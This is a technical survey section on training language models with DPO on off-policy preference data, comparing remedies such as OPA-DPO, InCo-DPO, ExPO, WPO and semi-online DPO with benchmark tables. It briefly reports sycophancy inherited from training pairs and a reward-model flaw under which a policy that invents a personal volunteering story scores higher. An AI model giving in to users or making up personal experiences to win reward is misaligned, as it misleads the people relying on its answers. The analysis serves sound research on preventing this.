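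The preference pairs contained no clear examples of giving in to the user. Only 4% of the data were multi-turn conversations, and chosen answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the behaviour made no difference. Across 15 students trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. However, larger models give in more often, so part of this correlation could reflect the difference in size between the two models.

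The effect also appeared with Tülu 3. The official DPO stage, which used answers a judge picked from many models, slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave in. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

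## How can off-policy answers be made easier to learn from?

Several remedies help DPO learn from answers the policy would not write. One brings the policy closer to the answers before DPO begins. Others bring the answers closer to the policy, give more weight to answers the policy is already likely to write, or replace old answers during training.

### Moving the model towards the data

OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), the method that Yang and colleagues built around GPT-4V's corrections, adds a stage of fine-tuning before DPO:

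1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V rates how badly each sentence misdescribes the image, and corrects the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains LLaVA to imitate the corrected answers, along with the preferred answers to the same prompts from the RLAIF-V data set.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference policy. Each original answer serves as the rejected answer in two pairs, one with its correction and one with the RLAIF-V answer.

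The new reference matters because a reward gap can make up only a limited deficit in log-probability. With β = 0.1, a gap of 2 makes up 20 nats, so a correction that starts 25 nats behind the original answer would still be 5 behind under the ideal policy. If fine-tuning first cuts the deficit to 10 nats, the same reward gap puts the correction 10 ahead. Fine-tuning can do this because its loss has no reference policy, so the push on an answer does not fade just because the answer has become much more likely. Zhao and colleagues similarly describe fine-tuning as able to bring new behaviour within reach, and offline preference optimisation as mostly reshaping existing behaviour.

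The table shows the share of LLaVA's answers on AMBER that contained invented content.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

Fine-tuning alone cut errors a lot, so the gap between the last two rows does not show that fine-tuning made DPO more effective. If each stage had cut errors by the same proportion as it did alone, the two together would have reached about 15.1% and 18.5%. The actual results are better, which suggests that the stages help each other. On a second test of invented objects, the combination beats the same kind of estimate for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

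Measurements of KL divergence support the explanation more directly, since DPO moved the smaller model only slightly whether or not it had been fine-tuned first. On 200 heavily corrected answers, fine-tuning moved the model an average of 0.276 nats per token from the original, and DPO then moved the fine-tuned model another 0.025 from its new reference. Without fine-tuning, DPO moved the original model 0.039.

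The method still needs a strong model to write the corrections, and the trained model mentioned only 47.9% of the objects in AMBER's images, down from 51.6%. The loss also needed extra terms. One trains the model to give a good answer a higher probability with the intact image than with a partly masked one. Without that term, 15.7% of the smaller model's AMBER answers ended in endless repetition, compared with 0.6% for the full method.

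Fine-tuning can also do harm if the new answers are too different from what the model would write itself. In Chen and colleagues' pilot experiment, imitating a stronger model's descriptions made LLaVA invent objects more often. OPA-DPO probably avoided this because GPT-4V kept most of LLaVA's own text.

Other methods apply the same idea more simply. *Agentic-DPO* (2026), which trains agents on an expert's actions, begins with supervised fine-tuning and keeps a fine-tuning term in the loss throughout, to prevent DPO from lowering the probability of the expert's action along with that of the rejected one. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tests each algorithm with and without fine-tuning on the chosen answers, because how much this helps depends on the model and data.

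### Moving the data towards the model

A strong model can also supply just the beginning of an answer. In *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B writes the first two to eight tokens and the policy writes the rest. The policy produces five answers to each prompt this way. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO.

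Such a small number of tokens can matter because the opening often determines what kind of answer follows. The score of an answer's first 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.81 with the score of the whole answer, though answers shorter than 100 tokens inflate this figure. A short opening also lowers an answer's log-probability relatively little. Four tokens with a probability of 0.01 each lower it by 18 nats, while a whole answer by another model can be hundreds of nats less likely than the policy's own.

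The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. Closeness measures how probable the answers are under the policy, and is about 1 for text the policy would typically write. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Who wrote the answers | Average score | Closeness | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| The policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
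| Qwen, continued by the policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| The policy, rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

Continuation kept most of Qwen's score advantage with almost no loss of closeness. Longer openings helped less and less, and scores fell beyond about 50 tokens. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, continuation beat the policy's own answers by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 2.7 on Arena-Hard. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their own method but used recommended settings for the on-policy baseline. They also sampled continuations with less randomness, but Gemma still reached 70.6% when randomness was equal.

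A higher score does not always mean a better answer. In one example, the policy replied that it was a language model without personal experiences, and ArmoRM scored this 0.08. When the policy continued from Qwen's opening, it told a story about its time as a volunteer tutor, and the score rose to 0.23. Training on such pairs teaches the model to make up personal experiences.

Complete rewriting changed the text more but helped no more than the policy's own answers. Its success seems to depend on the information the policy is given. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), two object detectors and two larger Qwen models listed the mistakes in LLaVA's image descriptions. LLaVA corrected them and added detail, and the checkers then examined the new version. The method discarded an example after three failed attempts (five for the larger model).

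In a test on 200 descriptions, LLaVA assigned its own corrections about the same average probability per token as the originals, but assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower probability. GPT-4V was also told to add detail, so it wrote more new text than in OPA-DPO. With 5,200 pairs, DPO on the self-corrections cut the share of AMBER answers containing hallucinations from 32.5% to 12.6%. But the share of objects mentioned fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, a much larger loss than OPA-DPO's. Lim and colleagues list the feedback as the model's own, although it relies on four outside models.

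For mathematics, the outside help can be just the final answer. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a model the correct final answer and had it write an explanation. They used this explanation as the chosen answer and the model's unaided attempt as the rejected one. They compared this with using an expert's solution as the chosen answer. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts solved a MATH problem after training. In the refreshed runs, the model wrote new answers during training.

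| Model and training | Own explanations | Expert solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fixed pairs | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refreshed pairs | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed pairs | 54.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, refreshed pairs | 60.4% | 49.3% |

The models' own explanations also did better in all four comparisons on GSM8K. With fixed expert solutions, the DPO loss fell almost to zero but accuracy improved little, as one would expect if slightly raising the probability of an unlikely answer is enough to bring the loss that low.

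The theory behind the method is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on an answer helps in proportion to that answer's probability under the policy, because the training has little effect on other answers. But any particular 200-token solution has a tiny probability, even if the policy wrote it. Nearly all the benefit must therefore come from effects on other answers, which Zhou and colleagues treat as negligible.

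*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) goes further by training the rewriter with reinforcement learning. The rewriter is a frozen copy of the model with a small set of trainable parameters added. It rewrites expert answers, which are then used for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO.

### Weighting pairs by their probability

Weighting leaves the answers unchanged and needs no new text. In 2024, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, a different group from the one behind ExPO, proposed multiplying the DPO loss for each pair by a weight for each answer. They reasoned that if one drew pairs from the current policy and kept those already in the data set, each pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its answers' probabilities. For long answers these products are far too small and variable to use, so the weight averages over tokens:

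w(x,y) = exp( (1/T) × Σ log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t)²] ).

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and gives the average probability of a token that the policy samples at that point. Dividing by it keeps an answer from scoring low just because the policy is uncertain about the next token. InCo-DPO measures closeness as the average of this weight.

Suppose that at every step the policy gives one token a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each. The inner sum is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The likely token then contributes log(0.7/0.52) = 0.30, and any other contributes log(0.1/0.52) = −1.65. A four-token answer with one unlikely token has a weight of exp((3 × 0.30 − 1.65)/4) = 0.83, and one with two unlikely tokens has a weight of 0.51. The loss on a pair of these answers is multiplied by 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42. Training treats the weight as a constant, so it does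 not push the policy to shrink the weight by making both answers unlikely.

On UltraFeedback, weighting raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are averages over five runs. Without the division by the inner sum, the Mistral model reached 22.0%.

Most of the benefit came from the weight on the rejected answer. Using that weight alone worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen answer's weight was worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. This fits the squeezing effect, since the weight reduces how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected answers that are already unlikely.

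A drawback of weighting is that the most informative answers may get the least weight. Adding better data helped far more. When Zhou and colleagues combined five of the policy's own answers per prompt with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the Mistral model reached 37.9% with ordinary DPO. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled these pairs and judged the final test, so some of that gain may reflect its preferences.

The weight is also only a rough correction for off-policy data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a proper correction divides the current policy's probability of an answer by that of the policy that wrote it. Suppose the current policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.1, and the policy that wrote them gave 0.01 and 0.5. The proper weights are 2 and 0.2, which favour the first answer, but weighting by the current policy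 alone favours the second. The proper correction needs the source's probabilities, which are rarely available for human text or closed models. Still, WPO consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

Nor does weighting prevent likelihood displacement, because WPO still optimises the relative margin, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes.

Filters, such as G-Zero's limit on Hint-δ, drop pairs instead of shrinking their weight.

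### Refreshing the answers during training

Even a policy's own answers become off-policy as it trains. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by varying how often they updated the answer-writing copy of the model with the policy's latest parameters. Online DPO updates the copy after every training step, semi-online DPO at a fixed interval, and offline DPO never. All the runs began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its own answers, so the comparison is about the age of the data rather than which model wrote it.

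For mathematics, a program checked final answers against known ones, and each pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The first two score columns show accuracy on mathematics, and the other two show chat results judged by GPT-4.

| Steps between updates | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
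| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 60.1% |

In mathematics, answers could come from a copy of the policy up to 100 steps old without any clear loss. In chat, updating the copy every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating it constantly, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where the score was 43.0% at 10 steps, 49.8% at 5 and 50.4% online. The safe interval probably depends on how far the policy moves as well as on the number of steps. The chat runs set β to 0.01, a tenth of its value in mathematics, which let the policy move further from its reference.

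The offline runs in mathematics also differed in keeping the original reference policy, while the online and semi-online runs updated it along with the copy that generated the answers. Without these updates, the online model's solutions became extremely short and its accuracy fell. Fresh answers and the updated reference may therefore both have contributed to the gain. In chat, every run kept the original reference, so the jump from 53.2% to more than 80% is better evidence that fresh answers help.

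Refreshing the answers requires constant generation and a source of new scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 for generation. A longer interval between refreshes lets the generation GPUs work through many prompts at once without waiting for the trainer, though the time saved depends on the software.

Any weakness in the scorer also has more chances to affect the policy. Answers in the chat runs grew longer because the reward model favoured length. Online training on chat alone cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics together raised it to 57.3%.

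The policy's better answer can still contain mistakes, which DPO would reinforce. To avoid this, *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier that is given the correct answer and detects whether a response contains any hallucination. A prompt yields a pair only if the policy has produced both a response with hallucinations and one without. The loss gives the most weight to pairs with an implicit reward margin near zero, on the grounds that the policy has already learned pairs with a large positive margin and that a large negative margin may mean the label is wrong. Over repeated rounds, the method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate by 50.8% on one test and 79.5% on another.

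### Costs and gains compared

The last column gives each method's result against the baseline named there, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable between rows.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Who ranks them | Extra computation | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | The policy; GPT-4V corrects them, and RLAIF-V supplies others | Nobody; corrections and RLAIF-V answers outrank the originals | GPT-4V's corrections and a round of fine-tuning | Inventions on AMBER: 11.6%, against 22.6% for DPO without fine-tuning |
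| InCo-DPO | Qwen begins and the policy finishes | ArmoRM | Five answers per prompt, with openings from a 72-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval: 71.9%, against 68.4% for the policy's own answers |
| Self-correction of Lim and colleagues | The policy, from a list of its mistakes | Nobody; verified corrections outrank the originals | Up to three rounds of correction and checks by four models | Inventions on AMBER: 12.6%, against 32.5% before training |
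| ExPO, fixed pairs | The policy, with and without the correct answer | Nobody; the explanation outranks the unaided attempt | Two kinds of answer per problem | MATH, Qwen: 54.3%, against 43.7% for expert solutions |
| WPO | Other models | GPT-4, in UltraFeedback | Very little | AlpacaEval, Mistral: 24.4%, against 20.6% for DPO |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | A recent copy of the policy | A reward model | Generation and scoring throughout training | AlpacaEval: 81.6%, against 53.2% offline |

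Some of these methods work better together. When Gemma rewrote Qwen's answers, adding WPO's weights raised its AlpacaEval result from 68.4% to 75.7%, presumably because the weights reduced the influence of the rewrites least like Gemma's own writing. But for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the same weights to InCo-DPO's pairs cut the result from 50.6% to 37.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the weighting made this model forget earlier training. WPO's developers had found that the weights slightly improved the same model's result, from 44.2% to 45.8%, when it trained on a mixture of its own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's, so the harm may come from the particular data or settings.
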